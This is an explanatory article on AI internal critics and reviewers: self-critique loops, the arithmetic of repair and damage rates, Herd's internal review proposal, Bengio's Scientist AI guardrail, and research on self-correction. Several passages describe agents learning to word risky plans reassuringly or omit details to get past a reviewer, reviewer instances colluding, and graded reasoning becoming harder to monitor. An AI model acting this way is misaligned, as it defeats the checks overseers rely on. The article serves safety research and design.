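# Internal critics: AI systems that review their own conclusions before acting

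## What an internal critic is and when review pays

An internal critic is a part of an AI system that examines the system's conclusions and planned actions before they take effect. For example, suppose an online shop's customer has two open orders, one for a lamp and one for a desk, and asks the shop's automated assistant to cancel the lamp. The assistant looks up both orders and prepares a cancellation, but uses the desk's order number. Before anything reaches the shop's database, the software makes a second call to a language model, sending it the conversation, the lookup results and the prepared cancellation, and instructing it to check that the order number fits the request. The model rejects the cancellation, so the assistant asks the customer which order to cancel, and the desk still ships.

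This scene is an illustration, but working systems contain all of its parts. *When Should Service Agents Reconsider?* (Chen, Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a customer-service agent with a check of this kind before refunds, cancellations and other changes to a firm's records. The check covers whether the action targets the right record, whether its scope is right (one item or the whole order) and whether it would block something the customer needs later. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar check on simulated retail tasks, where reviewing proposed cancellations raised a small agent model's success rate. *CARE* (2026) documents the same underlying mistake in a live conversation with a real customer, who named one merchant while the agent looked up and reported on a three-day-old order from another. The conversation ended in a transfer to a human before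 anyone had checked the order the customer meant.

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Its context is the text it receives in a given call: the instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents or results the software has added. An agent is a language model that software runs in a loop so that it can act as well as answer. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests, such as "cancel order 1182", that the surrounding software carries out. Reinforcement learning is a training method in which software scores a model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it, among other things, to train models as critics.

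The generator is the model, or the call to a model, that produces the answer, plan or action under review, and the critic is the model or call that judges it. One model can fill both roles. When a critic rules on an agent's action, "reviewer" is the more natural word. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of the earlier literature by Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, splits the process into an initial response, feedback on it, and a refined response. Some systems skip the feedback and ask directly for a better answer, so developers have no separate criticism to inspect.

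### Four design choices

Somebody building a critic has to settle who it is, what it sees, how it reaches a verdict and what the verdict does.

The cheapest form of review is self-critique, in which the model that generated a conclusion also checks it, under new instructions. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, built agents in which a single model plans the next step, writes the tool call and then verifies it, with a different prompt for each role. The main worry about self-critique is that a model may overlook its own errors for the same reason that it made them. Cross-model review uses a different model as the judge. Sawarni and colleagues paired agents running on GPT-5 nano and Claude Haiku 5.5 with a reviewer running on GPT-6 Luna. The reviewer can also be the smaller model, and much of the earlier cross-model work that Kamoi and colleagues surveyed used small, specially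 trained models to correct large commercial ones.

A reviewing model can only judge what its context contains. The retail reviewer of Sawarni and colleagues receives the store's policy, the descriptions of the available tools, the visible conversation and the proposed tool call. It cannot query the database, so if the agent never looked up a customer's second order, the reviewer cannot find out that the order exists. Sah and colleagues varied the context, using one verifier that works from general rules of correctness and another whose prompt also contains the store's own procedural rules. A developer may also withhold information by running the critic in a fresh context, meaning a new session without the conversation that produced the output. The critic then never reads the generator's reasoning and so cannot simply follow it. Other designs give the critic information the generator never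 had, such as the result of running a program or a web search. When a model criticises and revises its own answer without such outside information, the process is called intrinsic self-correction.

In the simplest designs, the wording of a prompt determines how the critic reaches its verdict. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) prints one such prompt in full. Under this prompt, the model must be a strict and skeptical critic without assuming that the answer is right or wrong. It may flag an error only if it can point to a specific factual mistake or logical fallacy, and it must not write a new answer. Each instruction guards against a different failure, such as deferring to the generator or finding fault for its own sake. More elaborate critics solve the problem again and compare results, run tests, score the answer as they learned to in training, or argue against an opponent.

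The verdict then has to have some effect, such as sending the output back for revision, blocking it, or passing the question to a person. The reviewer in Sawarni and colleagues' retail experiment may approve a proposed call, replace it with another, or suggest one question for the customer. In Sah and colleagues' system, a rejected action goes back to the generator with the criticism, for up to three attempts. After that, the software executes the latest proposal anyway so that the episode can continue. Sah and colleagues chose this rule for an experiment and counted the resulting violations, but in a real shop it would let a wrong cancellation go through even after the reviewer had correctly objected three times.

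### The arithmetic of review

A second look can spoil a right answer as well as mend a wrong one. Let a be the generator's accuracy on the first try. Let h be the repair rate, the share of wrong answers that review turns right, and d the damage rate, the share of right answers that review turns wrong. After review, the right answers are those that were right and survived plus those that were wrong and got mended:

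accuracy after review = a(1 − d) + (1 − a)h

Subtracting a gives the change, (1 − a)h − ad. Review therefore helps only if (1 − a)h is larger than ad, or, put as a ratio, if

h/d > a/(1 − a).

A critic with a repair rate of 40% and a damage rate of 5% can raise or lower accuracy, depending on how often the generator is right. If the generator is right on half of 1,000 questions, review corrects 200 of the 500 wrong answers and makes 25 of the 500 right ones wrong, so accuracy rises from 50% to 67.5%. If the generator is right on 90% of them, review corrects 40 of the 100 wrong answers but makes 45 of the 900 right ones wrong, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.5%.

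| First-try accuracy | h/d must exceed | Change with h = 40%, d = 5% | Highest damage rate that h = 40% can offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | +17.5 points | 40% |
| 75% | 3 | +6.25 points | 13.3% |
| 90% | 9 | −0.5 points | 4.4% |
| 95% | 19 | −2.75 points | 2.1% |

Reitich (2026) derives this break-even condition in *Correction and Corruption* and stresses that the underlying formula holds exactly for any set of answers graded before and after review. Liu and Meng reached the same condition independently. At 95% accuracy, even a critic that fixed every error would lower accuracy if it spoiled more than one right answer in nineteen. Zhang (2026), who uses the same formula in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, explains that an accurate model has many right answers that a critic could spoil and few wrong ones it could fix. A better generator therefore needs a more careful critic,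 especially about overturning right answers.

A second reason may be that the errors a strong model still makes are the hard ones. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models and found that the strongest, at 94% accuracy, repaired 16.7% of its errors, while the weaker two repaired more than a quarter of theirs. By the formula, review improves the strongest model's accuracy only if the damage rate is below about 1.1%.

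An experiment by Reitich shows how much the two rates can vary on the same questions. He had one model solve 500 arithmetic problems again after seeing another model's worked solutions. After seeing Mistral's solutions, Llama 3.2 corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but changed 114 of its 419 right answers to wrong ones, and its accuracy fell from 83.8% to 67.4%. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 of its 327 wrong answers and lost 10 of its 173 right ones, and its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%. Neither model was asked to criticise anything, so the experiment tests the accounting and the effect of outside advice more than it tests critics. It does show that h and d depend on the combination of models, instructions and questions, and that a developer cannot carry them over from one system to another without measuring again.

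Tests of internal critics can mistake a change in format for a correction, because grading software sometimes fails to extract the answer from free text. If the first reply gives the right answer in a form the software cannot read, and the second gives the same answer in a readable form, the software records a correction although the content did not improve. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates changes in format from changes in content and finds that, in its data, format accounts for almost all of the difference between apparent gain and apparent loss.

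Two more rates describe a critic that only accepts or rejects. Its catch rate is the share of wrong or harmful outputs that it rejects, and its false alarm rate is the share of sound outputs that it rejects. If rejection leads to a new attempt, these rates help determine the repair and damage rates. If the critic catches 80% of errors and the generator then fixes half of those, the repair rate is 40%. If the critic rejects 10% of sound outputs and the generator makes half of those worse, the damage rate is 5%. So in the worked example, the critic could be quite good at judging outputs and the generator poor at revising them.

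If rejection instead leads to a question for the customer, the reviewer can't turn a right answer into a wrong one, and whether review is worthwhile depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 cancellations and 950 of them are correct. A reviewer with a catch rate of 60% and a false alarm rate of 10% stops 30 wrong cancellations and needlessly interrupts 95 customers. Leaving aside the cost of running the reviewer, this is worthwhile if a wrong cancellation harms the shop more than about three needless questions. Zhang's formula includes the same idea as two weights, one for the harm of a spoiled answer relative to the benefit of a repaired one and one for computation, though his experiments weight repair and harm equally and set the weight for computation to zero.

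The break-even condition also suggests reviewing selectively. Among requests that the generator often gets wrong, a/(1 − a) is small, so even a weak critic can help. Chen and colleagues leave routine requests on a fast path and add the check before a change to the records only when a request has become complicated, for instance because it involves several orders or asks for an exchange if the item is in stock and a refund otherwise. They do this because of delay, computing cost and the customer's patience, but the break-even condition also supports it, provided that the critic's own rates don't get much worse on the harder requests.

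### Is checking easier than producing?

All of this assumes that a critic can tell right from wrong where the generator could not, and it is not obvious why it could when both are the same model. The usual answer is that checking an answer is often easier than producing one. Kamoi and colleagues name this as the hypothesis behind self-correction and trace it to work from 2022. *The Future of Facts* (2026) finds older versions of the idea in psychology, where people recognise a name more easily than they recall it, and in computer science, where the unsolved P versus NP question is whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check.

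An equation is a clear case where checking an answer is easier than finding it. Finding a number x for which x³ + 2x = 33 takes a method or some trial and error. Checking x = 3 takes only substitution, which gives 27 + 6 = 33. The check is short, uses different steps from the search, and clearly exposes a wrong answer. Longer reasoning can work in a similar way. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) compares a proof to a route from a starting point to a conclusion, where the generator has to find the whole route but the critic only has to confirm that each step of a given route is valid.

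There is some evidence that this advantage survives in hard mathematics. *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models judge each step of their own solutions and compared their verdicts with those of human annotators. Each model judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. A critic that approved every step would only match the share written correctly, so each model must have rejected more wrong steps than correct ones.

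An answer about a medical image can't be checked by substitution. If a model says that the abnormality in a chest scan is in the left lung, the critic must find the abnormality and decide which side it is on, which repeats the original task with a plausible answer already in view. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six fairly small models that accept both images and text on five collections of medical questions. Each model judged its own answers in a fresh context, and on average the models accepted 71.0% of the wrong ones, a catch rate of 29%. Even when the models solved the questions they had got wrong again without seeing their first answers, they made the same error, or one compatible with it, in 79.0% of cases.

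In some tasks, producing an answer is easier than checking one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that production gets easier as the number of acceptable answers grows, because the generator needs only one of them, while the critic must be able to judge any answer it receives. For example, anyone can draw two networks of dots and lines that differ in structure, but no known method quickly decides, for every possible pair, whether two networks are the same one drawn differently. In experiments with invented facts, *The Future of Facts* finds that models verify better than they generate, but only within a certain range of exposure to the fact during training.

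A single review can include both mechanical checks and interpretation. Comparing the order number in a proposed cancellation with the number in the lookup result is mechanical, like checking a solution by substituting it into an equation. But if the customer said "the one from last week" and two orders arrived that week, the reviewer has to interpret the same ambiguous sentence the agent just interpreted.

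## Proposals to build a reviewer into an AI agent

Engineers built checks on unreliable machinery long before language models existed. In the doer/checker pattern, a complex component called the doer works out what a machine should do, and a simpler one called the checker tests each command against safety limits and can block the command. In a self-driving car, the doer might be a trained planner that proposes a path through traffic, while the checker only calculates whether the path keeps enough distance from every obstacle. Engineers make the checker responsible for safety because they can test a distance calculation thoroughly, whereas nobody can prove that the planner always chooses well.

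Stopping is not always safe, though. An aircraft in flight, for example, can't switch off its flight controls. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha, describes the Simplex architecture, which adds a fallback. A complex, high-performance controller normally runs the machine, with a simple, verified controller as a backup. Engineers calculate in advance the range of conditions from which the simple controller can still recover, and the software switches to it if the machine is about to leave that range. Similarly, a program can sort a list with a fast, unverified routine, check that the result is in order and contains the same items, and use a slow, verified routine if it doesn't pass.

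These designs work because the checker is simple enough to verify and because a program can calculate what counts as safe. A language model that reviews another model's plans has neither advantage, so the proposals below need another reason to trust the reviewer.

In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, gave critics a wider role than vetoing actions. In his model of the mind, a critic detects a kind of trouble, such as an obstacle or a contradiction, and starts a way of thinking suited to it. He also sorted critics by when they act. Correctors respond to an action already under way, suppressors block an action before it starts, and censors keep the idea from arising. Pre-action review in an AI agent resembles a suppressor, while training a model not to propose harmful actions is closer to a censor.

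### Herd's internal independent review

*Internal independent review for language model agent alignment* (Seth Herd, 2023) proposes using language models to review the plans of agents built from language models. Herd starts from a forecast that such agents are a likely route to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He put the chance that they would reach AGI soon at about 40%, and guessed that it would take four years, give or take two. If he is right, safety methods have to suit the agents that developers will build anyway.

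He next assumes that such an agent consists of many separate calls to a model, which he compares to a committee that brings in a new member for each question. Once the agent has a plan, the software can open a fresh context, supply only the plan and the goals, and ask the model for criticism. The reviewer's context leaves out the earlier steps, during which the generator may have reasoned its way to a bad idea or slipped into imitating a villain from the fiction in its training data.

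Suppose a company asks an agent to cut its storage bill, and the agent plans to delete old backups. Herd's scheme uses separate calls to a model to assess how likely the plan is to achieve the company's goals, how it could fail and what its worst side effect might be. One response is that the company could lose records it must keep by law. New instances of the model then estimate the chance of that outcome, and ordinary code averages their answers. If five instances answer 2%, 5%, 4%, 30% and 4%, the average is 9%. If the likelihood and severity exceed set thresholds, the agent must revise the plan with the danger spelled out in its prompt, or ask a person. Averaging evens out random differences between calls, but it can't correct for a legal duty that all five instances overlook.

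When a reader asked whether the reviewer's score was meant for training the agent, Herd replied that it applies only to decisions. If the predicted harm exceeds a threshold, the agent does not act, or at least asks for human review. Developers could prevent the user from overriding the refusal. His proposal therefore differs from Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model's criticisms of its own answers help produce training data.

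Herd's main safety argument is that an instance that deliberately produced a harmful plan would have to outsmart a whole system of other instances. This assumes the other instances don't cooperate with it. He thinks short memories make collusion less likely and suggests mixing different models, but he accepts that instances of the same model given similar prompts could still collude. A plan can also influence its reviewer if it includes claims that it is very safe and beneficial, because the reviewer may treat those claims as evidence or even as instructions. Herd sees no obvious pressure on models to write plans this way, though that depends on how developers train them.

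A reviewer also needs criteria for judging the plan. Herd would put safety goals in the agent's instructions, such as checking with the user before any step that costs more than a set sum. But if the generator and reviewer misread a goal in the same way, the plan passes. For this and other reasons, Herd doesn't think internal review makes an agent trustworthy enough to run on its own. He would add training for good behaviour and have outside reviewers, both human and AI, read the agent's recorded reasoning.

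He expects developers to adopt internal review because it has a low "alignment tax", the extra work and expense of making a system safe. A business already wants to catch plans that would fail or waste money, and it can extend that check to cover harm with little extra work. The customer-service agent that Chen and colleagues describe fits this prediction, since its check protects the firm's own records. Another advantage, according to one commenter, is that developers can test the reviewing component separately, as often as they like, before relying on it.

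Another commenter doubted that good review would be cheap. He argued that a short prompt would produce shallow criticism of a plan with wide social effects, and that the reviewer would need whole textbooks in its context. He added that each safety measure takes staff and computing power and slows the product down, and that AI companies have dozens of such ideas to choose from. Herd answered that most of these limitations apply to any kind of AGI that people are likely to build first, and that companies would adopt a method that was both reliable and cheap.

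The adoption argument is strongest where a mistake hurts the agent's owner. Deleting records that a company must keep hurts the company, so a commercial check should catch it. A profitable plan to mislead customers might pass the same check, and the developer has less commercial reason to pay for a reviewer that objects. Herd expects developers to face pressure to loosen a reviewer that vetoes too many plans. He also notes that the incentive to keep other safeguards weakens when models rarely propose harmful actions.

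Herd later extended the proposal into "System 2 alignment", named after psychologists' term for slow, deliberate reasoning. By then, developers were using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before answering. The extended proposal combined review with two other methods. In deliberation, the model compares lines of thought, and in thought management, it considers whether it is thinking about the right things. Developers could script these methods, as in the original proposal, or train them into the model. Herd's example of training is OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers.

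Herd would have the reviewer check new subgoals and changes to memory as well as tool calls, with more effort for more important decisions. An agent that keeps notes and sets itself subgoals can drift from its instructions before it does anything visibly wrong. For instance, it might decide that "person" includes any thinking machine, which would change the meaning of every rule about people. Herd admits he doesn't know whether these checks would keep a very capable agent safe. One difficulty is that a model trained to reason at length might not change course just because the software inserts a refusal into its context and lets it continue.

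### A predictor without goals

Herd's reviewer is the same kind of system as the agent it reviews. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, and his colleagues think this is the wrong foundation for reviewing very capable agents, because models that learn by imitating people or pursuing rewards may acquire goals of their own and deceive. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen et al., 2025), they propose a "Scientist AI" that explains data and estimates probabilities but doesn't pursue outcomes. Among other uses, it could serve as a guardrail that checks an agent's output before that output can affect the world.

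The guardrail considers the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimates the probability that the proposed action violates at least one of them, and blocks the action if that probability is above a limit. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the rule forbids disrupting customers, which might cover only outages or also slowdowns. If the patch has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage and a 6% chance of causing an outage or a slowdown, a guardrail with a 1% limit blocks it, even though the patch would be allowed under the narrower reading.

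*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) restates the test as a comparison between acting and abstaining. The comparison uses log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), where p is the probability of harm. If that probability is 0.1% when the system abstains and 2% when it acts, acting multiplies the odds by about 20. An increase from 50% to 51.9%, the same number of percentage points, raises the odds by only about 8%. A limit on the difference in log-odds therefore restricts actions that create a new danger more than actions that add a little to an already large one.

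All of this depends on the estimate being trustworthy, so the predictor has to separate what is true from what people write. A model that learned only to continue text might call an action safe because people usually describe such actions as safe. In the Scientist AI's training data, measurements and proofs therefore count as facts, while most other text is recorded as a claim made by a particular source. The predictor has to work out whether the claim is true as part of explaining why someone made it. Bengio and colleagues assume that it will also do this for subjects with few verified facts, but acknowledge that this needs testing.

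The design also rules out any training signal based on the consequences of using the predictions, including choosing between versions of the predictor by how well they did after release. If developers rewarded the predictor whenever customers were happy with its verdicts, it could learn to give low estimates of harm because they please people. Later events may still enter a future training set as ordinary observations, and the predictor can forecast what its own answer would cause, as long as it isn't rewarded for those effects.

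Estimates also have errors, and the limit has to allow for them. If the predictor puts the chance of harm at 0.8% but the true figure could plausibly be 3%, a 1% limit gives little protection. Bengio and colleagues would use a stricter limit when the estimate is uncertain. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) works out a mathematical version of this caution for a predictor that weighs many theories of the world. With probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every step:

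true chance of harm ≤ largest value of [P(theory given data) × P(harm under theory)] / [δ × P(true theory)]

The numerator is calculated for every theory, and the formula uses the largest value. P(true theory) is the probability the predictor assigned to the correct theory before seeing any data, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. The proof uses the fact that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the correct theory's probability never falls below δ times its starting value as data come in. When that holds, the correct theory's term in the formula is at least as large as the true chance of harm, so the largest term is too.

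The bound is very cautious. If the correct theory started at 10% and δ is 5%, the denominator is 0.005. A theory with only 0.1% support that predicts harm with certainty then raises the bound to 20%, so a guardrail using this bound would block many actions that are safe according to nearly all the evidence. The guarantee also requires the correct theory to be among those considered, and nobody knows what starting probability it had.

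Even an accurate estimate leaves the worry that training might produce a predictor that hides danger. Bengio and colleagues argue that this is unlikely because serious harm would require many false estimates that fit together, or very large errors, and nothing in the training rewards such a pattern. Their main theorem is

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among those that fit the training objective equally well, before training favours any of them. C is the largest factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a million and C were 100, the chance would be at most one in 10,000. The paper argues that R and C are small but does not measure them. The theorem also doesn't cover honest mistakes, misuse, inputs designed to fool the predictor, or dangers that the training data don't reveal.

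The full Scientist AI is still only a design. The 2026 paper states what converting raw text into facts and claims must achieve but gives no finished procedure for doing it. For the short term, Bengio and colleagues suggest adapting existing language models as guardrails, which they describe as not perfectly reliable. Such a guardrail is much more like Herd's reviewer than like the predictor in the theorems.

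### Training an agent against its reviewer

A reviewer can lose its value if developers train the agent with it in place. Suppose an agent is rewarded only for completing a task, and it can't complete the task unless the reviewer approves its plan. Reinforcement learning will then favour whatever gets plans approved. The agent may learn to make safer plans, but it may also learn to describe risky plans in reassuring language or leave out details the reviewer would object to. All of these earn the same reward, so the training doesn't favour honesty over deception.

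Herd originally answered that his agents did not learn this way. They would improve by recording experiences and skills in text files, and the reviewer's verdicts would never adjust the model. The commenter who had asked about training was pessimistic, because continuous reinforcement learning on the whole agent seemed an obvious way to make it more capable. He suggested that developers instead finish training the agent, freeze it, and only then add the reviewer. This prevents the verdicts from training the agent directly, but it also means the agent can't learn from its work through further training. Developers could still let the verdicts influence the next version by training it on records of approved and rejected plans.

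The argument continued after reasoning models made reinforcement learning common. In the discussion of *AGI with RL is Bad News for Safety*, a commenter who appears to be Herd replied that people will build agents trained with reinforcement learning even if laws forbid it, so safety researchers have to plan for them. He thought they could probably be made safe without a major change in policy or research direction, but said he did not know. Someone replied that training models to get things done in the real world is more dangerous than training them on mathematical problems, and predicted that this more dangerous training would soon be common.

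Developers who decide to keep a check out of training can also include it by accident. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026), by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses an OpenAI investigation which found that the company's training had accidentally graded some models' written reasoning. Such grading can teach a model to write reasoning that looks good, which makes the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Anthropic had made a similar mistake, which affected 8% of the reinforcement learning episodes for several models. OpenAI's investigation concluded that the accident was unlikely to have made its models substantially harder to monitor. That is mildly reassuring about accidental exposure, but it is little evidence about an agent whose reward regularly depends on getting past a reviewer.

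The Scientist AI faces the same problem with the agent it reviews. Its training rules keep the predictor from learning to please anyone, but they don't stop an agent from learning which actions the predictor underestimates. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the predictor to evaluate agents during training and to propose safe changes, which would give an agent more opportunity to adapt to it. They say more research is needed on agents that hide their goals, and that stronger guarantees would probably require limits on how developers build the agent.

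### A reviewer made from the same model

A fresh context removes the conversation but doesn't change the model's training. If the model doesn't know that a certain command also deletes the backups, a new instance won't know it either. Herd acknowledged that language models had "dramatic blind spots" and hoped that more elaborate questioning would help. His evidence was Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a model explores and evaluates several lines of reasoning. It raised success on a number puzzle from 4% to 74%, but the puzzle is a favourable case because simple arithmetic shows whether a solution is right. More questions can bring out knowledge that the model failed to use, but can't supply a fact it never learned.

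Herd's other answers are to use different models and to give the reviewer tools. *AI Safety* similarly recommends combining the Scientist AI's predictions with varied and partly independent controls. These measures help to the extent that the reviewers make different mistakes, which depends on more than which companies built them. The Scientist AI would avoid one source of shared faults because its developers would train it from scratch, without first teaching it to imitate people. But it and the agent can both still miss a new danger if neither system's data describes it.

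### Harm spread over many steps

An agent can do harm through a series of steps that each look harmless. It might copy a customer database to a temporary folder to test a report, later make the folder public so that a colleague can open it, and then post the link. A reviewer that sees only one step at a time may approve all three. Small risks also add up. If a guardrail allows any action with up to a 1% chance of harm, an agent that takes 50 such actions with independent risks has up to a 39% chance of causing harm at least once.

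One reply is to review the whole plan, as Herd proposes, because the danger may be clear when all the steps appear together. That works if the agent has written the plan down and keeps to it, but agents often decide on later steps only after seeing the results of earlier ones. Another reply is to forecast each action's consequences, as the Scientist AI would. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested forecasting with existing language models. In its main comparison, the same model usually served as both agent and predictor.

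They compared three arrangements. In the first, the agent worked without forecasts. In the second, it received forecasts as advice that it could ignore. In the third, a forecast could block an action, and the agent then had to revise it. The table shows the results for office-style computer tasks, on scales from 0 to 100.

| Agent model | Safety, no forecast | Safety, advice | Safety, gate | Task completion, no forecast | Task completion, gate |
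|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 85.2 |

The gate made all four agents safer on these tasks, while advice made two of them less safe. This supports giving the reviewer the power to block actions, although the gate used about six times as much text processing as working without forecasts, and two agents completed noticeably fewer tasks. The benefit was less consistent in simulated household work, where the gate raised the share of tasks that Gemini completed with confirmed safety from 20.4% to 33.0% but lowered GLM's from 28.3% to 21.2%. When Zhao and colleagues kept Qwen as the agent and used other models to make the forecasts, the gate again improved safety on the computer tasks, but Qwen completed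 somewhat less work.

The forecasts became substantially less reliable for later steps, where they are most needed to catch harm that builds slowly. A predictor could also have good overall accuracy while missing most of the risky steps. For example, if 5 steps in 100 are risky, a predictor that labels every step safe is right 95% of the time but catches none of the risky ones.

Better forecasts might not be enough either. When the researchers deliberately corrupted the forecasts, some of the safety gains remained, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent stop and think again, whether or not the forecast is right. Agents also still broke safety rules later in the task when the researchers gave them forecasts verified by trying the action in an isolated test environment. An accurate forecast about copying the database doesn't prevent the agent from posting the link two steps later,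 so the reviewer has to keep track of what earlier steps have made possible.

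## One model criticising its own answers

Self-critique needs only a few prompts and a loop, with no second model, training data or outside tools. Researchers argued through 2023 and 2024 about whether it works, and much of the disagreement arose because their experiments gave the critic different amounts of help.

### The loop, step by step

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes a version that later researchers tested repeatedly. One model carries out three steps, each with its own prompt. It answers the task, writes feedback on what could be better after being shown the task and its answer, and then uses that feedback to revise the answer. Software repeats the feedback and revision steps until the feedback contains a stop signal or the loop reaches its limit, which was four rounds in the paper's experiments. Each revision prompt also includes the earlier drafts and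 feedback, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake.

In one example, a model is asked to write a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N. Its first draft adds them one at a time. The model then criticises the draft as slow and suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it uses in the revised program. For N = 1,000, the formula takes three operations instead of a thousand additions.

The prompts contain worked examples of good feedback, which points to a particular passage and proposes a particular change. Specific feedback mattered most when the task was to rewrite a review to express the opposite opinion. ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic advice and 0 when the loop skipped the feedback step. When the task was to make programs faster, it scored 27.5, 26.0 and 24.8 under the same three conditions.

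Madaan and colleagues tested the loop on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Some gains were large. When GPT-4 had to write a sentence containing up to 30 given concepts, its score rose from 15 to 45. In dialogue, evaluators preferred the refined reply in 74.6% of comparisons and the original in 25.4%. That 49-point gap measures how often people preferred the refined reply, not how much better it was, and a slightly better reply can win nearly every time. Most of the improvement came early. On the concept-writing task, the average score across models rose from 29.0 to 40.3 after one round, 46.7 after two and 49.7 after three.

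In mathematics, the loop barely improved accuracy. GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%, ChatGPT went from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-4 from 92.9% to 93.1%. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, although about a quarter of its answers were wrong. Even if all its remaining criticisms concerned wrong answers, it would have caught only about 24% of its errors.

The method also needs a reasonably capable model. Vicuna-13B, a small model of the time, could produce first drafts but often failed to write feedback in the required format. Even when the researchers supplied good feedback, it repeated its old answer.

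### Carrying lessons into a new attempt

Whereas Self-Refine edits a draft, *Reflexion* (2023) has an agent start the task again with a note about what went wrong. After an attempt, the environment returns a score or a success-or-failure signal. The model uses this to write a short lesson, which the software adds to the context of the next attempt. For example, an agent that failed to find a mug in a simulated kitchen might note that it wasted time on the cupboards and should check the desk first. The model itself doesn't change, so the agent keeps the lesson only while the note is in its context.

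*Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent with an evaluator that scores its progress after each action. If the score is zero, the model writes a new plan, which the software stores in a memory that holds only the three most recent entries. This keeps the context short, but the agent can forget a lesson and repeat the original mistake.

In the original experiments, success rates rose by 22 percentage points on simulated household tasks over 12 rounds of learning, by 20 on questions that require combining several facts, and by up to 11 on programming. These gains depend on being able to try again. A program that fails its tests does no harm, but if a shop's assistant cancels the wrong order, writing itself a note about the mistake won't restore the order. The gains also depend on having a score. A household simulator can report whether the mug reached the table,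 but most factual questions have no comparable check. Kamoi and colleagues point out that in the factual-question experiment, the software produced the feedback by comparing each answer with the correct one.

### The dispute over self-correction

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) examined what happens without that help. Their central question was why a model that can correct its answer would not give the right one to begin with. They used three question sets on which earlier papers had reported gains: GSM8K, which contains school-level maths word problems; CommonSenseQA, which has multiple-choice questions about everyday life; and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts.

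They ran each test two ways. In one, the software compared each answer with the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. In the other, the model reviewed every answer and had to decide for itself whether to change it. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model and questions | First answer | Review, right answer known | One round of review, unaided | Two rounds, unaided |
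|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

When the software has the right answer, it never lets the model revise a correct one, so the damage rate is zero. The model can also succeed by elimination. CommonSenseQA offers five options per question. Suppose a program took GPT-3.5's first answers, was told which were wrong, and guessed at random among the options not yet tried. On average, it would fix a quarter of the errors in the first round and a third of the rest in the second, raising accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%. GPT-3.5 reached 89.7%, so random guessing could match most of its apparent self-correction.

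Without access to the right answers, no model in the study improved on any of the collections. GPT-4 was tested on only 200 questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA and 100 from HotpotQA, so a difference of two or three points could be chance. GPT-4's fall from 95.5% to 89.0% on GSM8K is a net loss of 13 questions. Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fell much further on GSM8K, from 62.0% to 36.5% after two rounds.

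Huang and colleagues also questioned the gain that Madaan and colleagues had reported on a task that involved writing text from a set of concepts. The original generation prompt didn't clearly say that the text had to include every concept, but the feedback prompt told the model to identify the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, ChatGPT covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first try, more than the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported after the full feedback loop. Adding the loop to the better prompt lowered coverage to 75.1%. In this case, the feedback had helped by supplying an instruction that should have been in the generation prompt.

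Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested models' ability to find errors separately from their ability to fix them in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. The leading models of the time struggled to find logical mistakes, even in clear-cut cases. When the researchers told a model where the mistake was and had it go back to that point, performance improved on all five reasoning tasks. Telling a model where a mistake is also tells it that there is one, so part of this improvement may have the same source as the gains in Huang and colleagues' aided test. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models still fail to locate mistakes in mathematical solutions, even when given a reference solution.

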